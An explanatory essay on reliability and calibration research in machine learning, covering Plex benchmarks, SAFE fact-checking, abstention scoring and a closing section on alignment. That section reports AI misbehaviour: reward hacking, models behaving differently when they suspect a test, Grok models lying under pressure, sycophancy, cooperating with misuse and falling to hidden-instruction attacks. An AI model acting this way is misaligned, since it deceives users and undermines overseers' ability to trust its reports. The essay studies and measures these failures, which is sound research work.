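| Robust generalization | Accuracy on familiar data, covariate shift, subpopulation shift |
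| Adaptation | Active learning, few-shot learning, few-shot uncertainty |

In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when a model trained on photographs of dogs is tested on a drawing of one. Subpopulation shift means testing on groups that were rare or absent in training. In active learning, the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Few-shot tasks allow 1 to 25 training examples per class.

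The tasks use 40 datasets, 14 for fine-tuning and 26 for testing on shifted data. The central rule is that a model must do well on all the tasks using its ordinary output probabilities, without redesign or tuning for each one. Tran and colleagues adopted this rule because methods built for open set recognition often did worse at other tasks. The rule still allows a separately fine-tuned copy for each training dataset, and the image and text versions of Plex have different last layers, so the tasks test a general recipe more than a single finished model.

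Two of the datasets were new. ImageNet ReaL-H tests label uncertainty, the disagreement among people about what an image shows. If six of ten raters call an animal a husky and four call it a wolf, the ideal prediction is 0.6 for husky and 0.4 for wolf. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the raters' distribution and the model's, which is zero only when they match. However, the dataset's source had skipped human review of images when several models' predictions matched the original ImageNet label. Tran and colleagues counted those images as unanimous, so some of the apparent human agreement is only agreement among models' predictions.

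NaLUE combines three collections of requests to digital assistants, over 50,000 in all, with about 260 intents. The model must predict a broad area of service, a domain and an intent. For a request to order dinner through Uber Eats, the correct labels are food delivery, Uber and order. The team held out 20% of the intents in each domain to make a hard open set test. A model might then identify a customer's request as being about a bank card but should be uncertain about what the customer wants done with it.

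### The recipe and the heteroscedastic layer

The Plex recipe has three parts. In *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*, Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022) noted that Plex's added parts had already worked well in networks trained from scratch. It was less clear whether they would still help after heavy pretraining or when combined.

1. **A pretrained transformer.** For images this is a ViT with up to 325 million parameters, pretrained on up to 4 billion images from JFT, Google's private collection. For text it is T5, a Google language model, with up to about 880 million.
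2. **BatchEnsemble in the later layers.** The image models use it in both pretraining and fine-tuning, which worked better than adding it at fine-tuning alone. For text, limited computing power restricted the team to fine-tuning.
3. **A new last layer, added at fine-tuning.** The text models use SNGP's Gaussian process without spectral normalization, because the pretrained representations already kept unlike inputs apart. The image models use a heteroscedastic layer.

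"Heteroscedastic" means that the amount of noise varies from one input to another. Mark Collier and others at Google had developed the layer for datasets with unreliable or ambiguous labels. An ordinary last layer computes one raw score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. The heteroscedastic layer instead computes a Gaussian distribution over the scores, with a mean μ(x) and a covariance matrix Σ(x) that both depend on the image x. It draws several sets of scores, converts each set to probabilities and averages them:

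p(y | x) = E[softmax(u / τ)], where u is drawn from N(μ(x), Σ(x))

Softmax is the usual way to convert scores to probabilities, and τ is a temperature that the researcher tunes. If the average score for husky is 2 higher than the score for wolf, then with τ = 1 and no noise, the probability of husky is 0.88. As a simplified example of noise, suppose the gap is 5 half the time and −1 the other half. The probability of husky is then 0.99 or 0.27, which average 0.63.

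The covariance lets the layer learn which classes people confuse. If the scores for husky and wolf tend to move in opposite directions, probability shifts between those two classes and the others hardly change. A full covariance matrix for 1,000 classes would need about 500,000 distinct numbers per image, so the layer uses a low-rank approximation. The layer is meant to capture data uncertainty, while BatchEnsemble captures model uncertainty.

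### Gains and failures

On the ordinary image test sets, Plex roughly halved the ECE of the same pretrained model without the additions. The gain was only about 0.01 because ECE was already low there, generally below 0.025. On shifted images, Tran and colleagues reported an improvement of roughly 3%.

The other results were mixed. The table compares the largest image models pretrained on JFT, with and without the additions. One row compares the text models instead. "Ensemble from scratch" means an ensemble of older convolutional networks without pretraining.

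| Test | Measure | Without additions | Plex | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.929 | 0.954 | 0.948 (heteroscedastic layer only) |
| ImageNet against Places365 | AUROC | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.838 (no additions, smaller pretraining set) |
| NaLUE, held-out intents | AUROC | 0.877 | 0.890 | 0.917 (Monte Carlo dropout) |
| Retina scans like those in training | Accuracy | 88.7% | 90.0% | 91.6% (ensemble from scratch) |
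| Retina scans from another country | Accuracy | 85.5% | 88.8% | 87.6% (ensemble from scratch) |

The first three rows are open set tests. In the first, a model trained on CIFAR-100 must detect images from CIFAR-10. All three use a simple score that treats an input as unfamiliar if the model's confidence is low. For images, the choice of score can matter more than using Plex. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's representation lies from the nearest class in the training data. With this score, the plain model reached 0.982 on the CIFAR test and Plex reached 0.984, so Plex's advantage fell from 0.025 to 0.002.

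On ImageNet against Places365, the plain model reached 0.880 with its highest raw output as the score instead of its highest probability, while Plex stayed at 0.831. The comparison may be unfair to Plex. Its results for the two scores are identical to three decimals, as they would be if the team took the highest averaged probability in both cases.

The team fine-tuned the models on retina scans from the United States, then tested them on both American scans and scans taken with different equipment in India. They suggested that pretraining failed to beat the older ensemble on the American scans because retinas look so unlike the web photographs in the pretraining data. That explanation fits the American result, but pretraining still helped on the Indian scans.

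Selective prediction on the Indian scans improved accuracy only up to certain referral rates. Beyond those rates, accuracy on the remaining cases fell for every model in the comparison, which means that the models were referring correct diagnoses and keeping confident mistakes. The heteroscedastic layer alone also did better than full Plex on these scans, with accuracy averaged over referral rates of 91.2% against 90.4%.

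Results on label uncertainty were also mixed. Models with a heteroscedastic layer, including Plex, matched the raters better than the plain model. Plex did better than every method except a deep ensemble on ImageNet ReaL-H, but did less well on the smaller CIFAR-10H. In toxic comment detection, where only about 10% of the training comments are toxic, Monte Carlo dropout was usually the strongest method.

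Few-shot calibration hardly improved with the additions, larger models or more pretraining data, and Tran and colleagues described it as still a challenging problem. This failure is important because a model that has seen only five examples of each class makes more mistakes, so reliable probabilities matter more.

Some of the largest gains came from pretraining rather than the Plex additions. In active learning on ImageNet, labeling the images with the smallest gap between the model's top two probabilities required 36% fewer labels than choosing images at random. Without pretraining, this strategy had no advantage over random choice. Plex also far outperformed an earlier model on rare subpopulations, but that model had no large-scale pretraining, which the team named as an important reason for the difference.

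### What the scaling correlations imply

Tran and colleagues rescaled 139 image metrics to run from 0 to 100 and averaged them into a reliability score. They then compared this score with training loss on JFT, a measure of how badly a model fits its pretraining data. The correlation was −0.977 for the overall score, −0.973 for robust generalization, −0.982 for adaptation and −0.762 for uncertainty. Loss accounts for about 95% of the variation in the overall score and 58% in the uncertainty score, based on the squared correlations.

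They do not give the number of models behind these correlations. Their open set results list 14 image models, of which 12 used JFT, and five of those started from the same pretrained network. If the correlations come from a similar set, they are rather uncertain. Even with 12 independent models, a correlation of 0.762 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.93.

The overall score also gives calibration little weight. ECE enters as 100 minus the error in percent, so halving an ECE of 2% moves that entry from 98 to 99 and raises the overall score by 1/139 of a point. A ten-point gain in accuracy on one dataset raises it ten times as much. The score will therefore mostly follow accuracy, and unsurprisingly, a good fit to the pretraining data predicts it.

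Some of the results suggest that a larger pretrained model could make special uncertainty methods unnecessary. Each step up in size took about four times as much computation, the same as training an ensemble of four smaller models, and the single larger model tended to beat that ensemble. Open set AUROC had a correlation of 0.99 with pretraining performance, higher than that of selective prediction. Detecting unfamiliar images seems to depend largely on having a good model of familiar ones.

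Both calibration measures correlated much more weakly with pretraining performance than the other measures did. In language, the choice of method affected calibration more than size did, and the medium Plex was on average better calibrated than the large model without additions. A sparse mixture of experts, which has many more parameters but uses only some of them for each input, raised the overall image score from 86.0 to 86.8 but lowered the uncertainty score from 92.7 to 92.0. Ensembling still helped at full size, and four large models together scored 88.5.

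Pretraining now accounts for most of the accuracy on shifted data and much of the ability to detect new classes, so special uncertainty methods have a smaller role, though calibration still depends on the methods researchers add. Tran and colleagues found that models pretrained on JFT were consistently better calibrated after fine-tuning than models pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-21K, whereas Minderer and colleagues had found no consistent effect of pretraining data. Minderer and colleagues had tested a family of convolutional models and applied temperature scaling, which removes general overconfidence, and either difference could explain the conflict.

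### Independent metrics in a study of over 500 models

In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) found far weaker connections between the parts of reliability. The Stanford researchers evaluated 234 existing models and 287 of their own on three tasks: identifying animals in camera-trap photographs, classifying land use from satellite images, and detecting cancer in lymph node tissue. They measured accuracy on familiar data, robustness to distribution shift, calibration, detection of out-of-distribution inputs, and adversarial robustness, which is resistance to small changes designed to fool the model.

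For most pairs of metrics, one explained less than 20% of the variation in the other. Calibration and robustness to shift were the most consistent exception, sharing about 20% to 32% of their variation across the three tasks. Corso and colleagues concluded that selecting a model on one metric does little to constrain its performance on the others.

Their funder, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warned standards bodies against creating a single test of reliability and noted that unmeasured properties, including real-world performance, might not improve along with the measured ones. CSET described almost all changes to training as improving only one metric at a time, and named pretraining as the most promising exception. This overstated how independent the metrics are. CSET's example was data augmentation, which it said had no clear benefit for calibration, but Corso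 and colleagues reported that the best augmented models made their largest gains in calibration. Ensembles also improved every metric except out-of-distribution detection.

Differences in measurement could explain much of the disagreement with the Plex correlations. Corso and colleagues defined robustness as accuracy on shifted data divided by accuracy on familiar data. Suppose one model scores 80% on familiar data and 60% on shifted data, and another scores 90% and 67.5%. Both have a robustness of 0.75. In Plex's score, the second model gets 7.5 more points for the shifted data, so higher general accuracy raises many of the score's entries at once.

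To remove differences between training methods, Corso and colleagues also divided the models into seven groups by method and subtracted each group's average before calculating correlations. Those differences include the benefit of pretraining. For example, if pretrained models score about 0.9 on two metrics and models trained from scratch score about 0.7 on both, the metrics are strongly correlated overall, but the correlation may vanish after the subtraction. In the raw scores, fine-tuned pretrained models did better on most metrics, as one would expect from Plex.

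Corso and colleagues also tested adversarial robustness, which Plex did not. Of the methods they tried, only training on adversarial examples improved it consistently, and in the animal task this training reduced accuracy on familiar data. Adding a measure of adversarial robustness to Plex might well have weakened its correlations.

The Plex correlations are therefore useful for choosing a model to start from, since a better pretrained model will probably do better on average. But two models of the same type and similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration or resistance to attack, so anyone approving a model for a use that depends on one of these properties has to test that property directly rather than rely on the correlations.

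## Language models and the dispute over alignment, 2023 to 2026

After Plex, Tran moved from testing pretrained models to building them. He says he worked at Google DeepMind on models from Bard, Google's first chatbot, through Gemini 2.5. He co-created Gemini-0801, the first Google model to lead the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers. He worked mainly on post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Around August 2025 he left for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he led post-training and was "model captain" for Grok 4.1, released that November. In June 2026 he moved to the AI company Elorian.

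### Checking long answers claim by claim

A classifier's prediction is right or wrong, which makes calibration fairly easy to measure. A chatbot's answer can run to several paragraphs and mix true claims with false ones. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), on which Tran was seventh of 12 authors, introduced an automatic fact-checker for such answers, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes the procedure. A language model splits the answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then takes each statement through five steps:

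1. Rewrite the statement so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
2. Drop it if it is irrelevant.
3. Write search queries for it.
4. Run them on Google.
5. Decide whether the results support the statement.

Suppose a chatbot writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes, both with her husband. SAFE should find support for her birthplace and the number of prizes, but not for the claim that she won both with her husband, so two of the three statements pass.

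Later researchers found faults at several of these steps. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Song and colleagues argued that the relevance check throws out many claims that SAFE could have verified. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that methods of this kind often miss facts that span several sentences. If one sentence says that a drug lowered blood pressure and the next limits this to patients over 60, a checker that splits them may approve the first claim without the age limit, which is not what the writer meant. The process is also slow and expensive, since a long answer can contain hundreds of statements.

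Another weakness of scoring answers by their share of supported statements is that a chatbot can raise its score by writing less. An answer with two safe facts scores 100%, while one with 40 true facts and two false ones scores 95%. *VeriFact* therefore added lists of facts that a good answer should include. SAFE nevertheless remained a point of comparison, and *ElementCheck* used it as a baseline in August 2026.

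### Scoring confidence and abstention

SAFE measures whether a model's claims are true, but not whether the model was uncertain about any of them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that ordinary grading trains models not to express uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with only a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.1 points on average, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

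They propose stating a confidence target t in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper mistakenly gives 2). A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and a model that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. Testers can repeat the questions at several targets to see whether the model abstains when it should, without asking it for a probability. The paper proposes adding this rule to established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. The argument about incentives is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did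 not train a model under the new rule to see how much less it would hallucinate.

They also show that good calibration cannot prevent hallucination in a model that has only been pretrained. Birthdays follow no pattern, so one can't be inferred from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but its output would then no longer match its training text, and that match is roughly what calibration means in their proof. Reinforcement learning during post-training can train a model to abstain, but it can also damage the calibration that pretraining produced.

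Some developers and testers now score abstention or confidence. The Decoder reported that xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record on AA Omniscience, a test of how often a model invents an answer instead of abstaining, by avoiding invented answers 78% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also gives a calibration error for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. xAI asks the model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence, and takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. This gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. If half the answers have a gap of 0.1 and half have a gap of 0.5, the ECE is 0.30 and the root mean square is 0.36.

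In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which carry out tasks using tools. The Princeton team ran 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. The team used twelve metrics to measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

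The consistency metric differs greatly from ordinary accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score is (2p − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five of its attempts, but also if it fails all five. If it succeeds in four of the five, it scores only 0.36.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability did. Calibration improved noticeably, but how well the agents' confidence separated successes from failures, measured by AUROC, improved only on the airline tasks. On GAIA it stayed about the same, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Calibration has long had this limitation in that an agent's confidence can be right on average and still not help its owner decide which results to check.

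Neither paper seems to derive from Plex. Kalai and colleagues start from learning theory and the scoring of school exams, and they don't discuss Plex. Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, and were also inspired by Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They cite Guo and colleagues' 2017 calibration paper, but neither Tran nor Plex. Their work still closely resembles Plex, since both projects borrow "reliability" from engineering and test calibration alongside robustness. The most likely explanation is that two groups facing the same problem drew on the same older ideas.

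### Three arguments that calibration is not alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Several researchers have given reasons to doubt that work on calibration and reliability contributes much to it. They criticize a kind of measurement that the whole field uses, not Tran in particular.

Calibration does not measure what an agent is trying to do. An agent that is 95% sure it can delete a log without anyone noticing, and succeeds 95% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can score highly on their own reliability metrics and still work towards something its user never wanted, and they leave value alignment out of their study. Calibration also does not guarantee honesty, since a model may know the right answer, be justifiably sure of it, and tell the user something else. This argument correctly shows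 that calibration is not sufficient for alignment, but it leaves open whether calibration helps.

**Some safety scores mostly measure capability.** *Safetywashing* (2024), by a team that included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with capability, higher than the average correlation of 67.5% among capability benchmarks. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the title calls safetywashing.

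Plex's overall reliability score is open to this criticism because it followed pretraining loss almost exactly. Calibration is much less so, if at all. *Safetywashing* lists it among the areas with relatively low correlations with capability, and in the Plex results it followed pretraining much less closely than the other measures. The choice of metric probably matters. The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use as their summary of predictability, rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it should follow capability more closely.

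Scores for avoiding sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, had a correlation of −66.8% with capability in the same analysis, so more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic. People worried about alignment have more reason to watch a property that gets worse as models improve than one that improves by itself.

**Tests with fixed answers are weak evidence about agents, and about models that recognize when they are being tested.** Rabanser and colleagues complain that most agent benchmarks report a single run in an unchanging environment, which doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. Benchmark answers may also be wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, measured calibration improved, because the faulty answer key had made correct, confident agents look overconfident.

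A language model may infer from a prompt's wording that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas an image classifier gives the same output either way. In xAI's alignment audit, Grok 4.20's responses expressed suspicion of a test 9% of the time, and xAI warned that the model could also suspect a test without expressing it. This problem is at least as bad for tests of honesty or sabotage as for tests of calibration, because a deceptive model would have more reason to change its behavior. It is therefore a reason to distrust tests in general, but no special reason to prefer alignment research to calibration research.

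### What calibration research offers alignment

Part of the disagreement is about what the reliability researchers were trying to do. The Plex paper's definition of reliability does not cover a model's aims. The more interesting question is whether the same methods are useful to alignment researchers.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), treats calibration as part of safety. It lists four problems (robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety) and puts calibration under monitoring, because people who supervise a model need to know when to rely on it. Hendrycks also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, but the two papers are compatible, since one can count calibration as safety work and still want proof that a given benchmark measures more than capability. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, similarly gives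 uncertainty estimation a supporting role, as a technique that can strengthen its main defenses against misaligned models.

Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The chatbot may then learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models can help. If three models grade a bad answer 8, 8 and 2, a developer who uses the lowest grade will catch it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Helping or Herding?* and found that ensembles beat single reward models. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, which agrees with the earlier finding that deep ensembles depend on diversity. But reward hacking did not disappear, because sometimes all the reward models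 overrated the same bad answer.

SAFE has also been used directly in alignment research. *Confirmation bias* (2025) is about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on questions that the supervisor can't easily judge. It adapts SAFE to check the statements in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about medical cases, legal cases and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. SAFE needed an added filter for statements that a Google search could not settle, such as opinions. Its reliance on search also limits its value for alignment, since a search cannot show what a model is trying to do.

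People have also moved between the fields. In 2023, Yarin Gal, a Plex co-author known for his work on Monte Carlo dropout, became research director of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. His appointment suggests that the government valued his expertise, but it is weak evidence that particular uncertainty methods reduce the risks the institute studies.

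### Grok 4.1 as a test case

Tran led the post-training of Grok 4.1, and xAI published figures on the model's factual accuracy and honesty. Its reinforcement learning drew on user preferences from real conversations and on reward models that generate reasoning before scoring a response.

xAI aimed to reduce factual errors in answers to people looking for information. It measured them on a sample of real user queries and on FActScore, which it describes as 500 biography questions. VentureBeat reported that the hallucination rate in the mode without reasoning fell from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast to 4.22% for Grok 4.1. On FActScore, the error rate fell from 9.89% to 2.97%.

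Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4 on honesty, however. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports results on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. The tester gives the model an incentive to lie, asks it separately what it believes, and counts a lie if the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it. Grok 4 lied on 43% of questions, and Grok 4.1 on 49% with reasoning and 46% without. In a sycophancy test, users suggest a wrong answer, for instance that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. Grok 4 accepted the wrong answer 7% of the time, and Grok 4.1 19% with reasoning and 23% without. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported both increases.

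xAI nevertheless states in the model card that honesty training lowered the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies. That could be true compared with a version that had no such training, but the card gives no figures for one.

The increase in sycophancy is more convincing than the increase in lying. With 1,000 questions, a difference of about four percentage points between two models could easily be chance, so the rise from 43% to 46% may mean nothing. MASK also counts a lie only on questions where the model has a consistent belief. A model that has consistent beliefs on 60% of questions and lies on 70% of them would score 42%, while a model that has consistent beliefs on 80% and lies on 60% of them would score 48%. The second model would look less honest, although it contradicts its beliefs less often when it has them.

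The two sets of figures also don't show that the same training made Grok more accurate and less honest, because the hallucination rates compare Grok 4.1 with Grok 4 Fast, while the honesty rates compare it with Grok 4. But Grok 4.1's own rates are enough to support the argument about aims. In the same mode, the model hallucinated on about 4% of information requests and contradicted its own beliefs on 46% of questions that pressed it to lie. Very few ordinary users apply that sort of pressure, so the 46% rate is not an estimate of how often it lies in normal use.

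Later figures for Grok 4.20 make the picture less one-sided. They are for the version that runs as a single agent.

| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 49% / 46% | 27% |
| Gives way to a user's wrong answer | 7% | 19% / 23% | 4% |
| Confirms a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Cooperates with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
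| Calibration error, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.58 | no figure | 0.19 |

Where Grok 4.1 has two figures, the first was measured with reasoning. xAI used a modified version of MASK for Grok 4.20, though it reports the same 43% for Grok 4 in both documents.

Calibration, honesty and resistance to sycophancy all improved between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, so a developer does not have to trade one for another. Some of the improvement in calibration may only reflect greater capability. If a model always claims 85% confidence, raising its accuracy from 25% to 45% cuts its calibration error from 0.60 to 0.40 without making it any better at judging itself. Other safety results, which calibration error does not measure, got worse. Attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads succeeded 5% of the time against Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. When the operator's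 instructions encouraged misuse, cooperation rose from 20% to 32%, which xAI attributes to the model following such instructions more closely.

xAI lists overconfidence under "loss of control" risk, next to deception and sabotage, although it classes it as a less than catastrophic harm. So at least one leading developer treats calibration as part of the same subject as alignment. The system card names no contributors, and Tran's part in Grok 4.20 is unclear. The Grok 4.1 card, for the model he did lead, has no calibration figure at all.

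Tran does not appear to have taken a public position on alignment. He came closest at the launch of Grok 4.1, when he listed fewer unnecessary guardrails among the things he liked about it. That remark is about models refusing too many harmless requests and does not show his view of the larger dispute.
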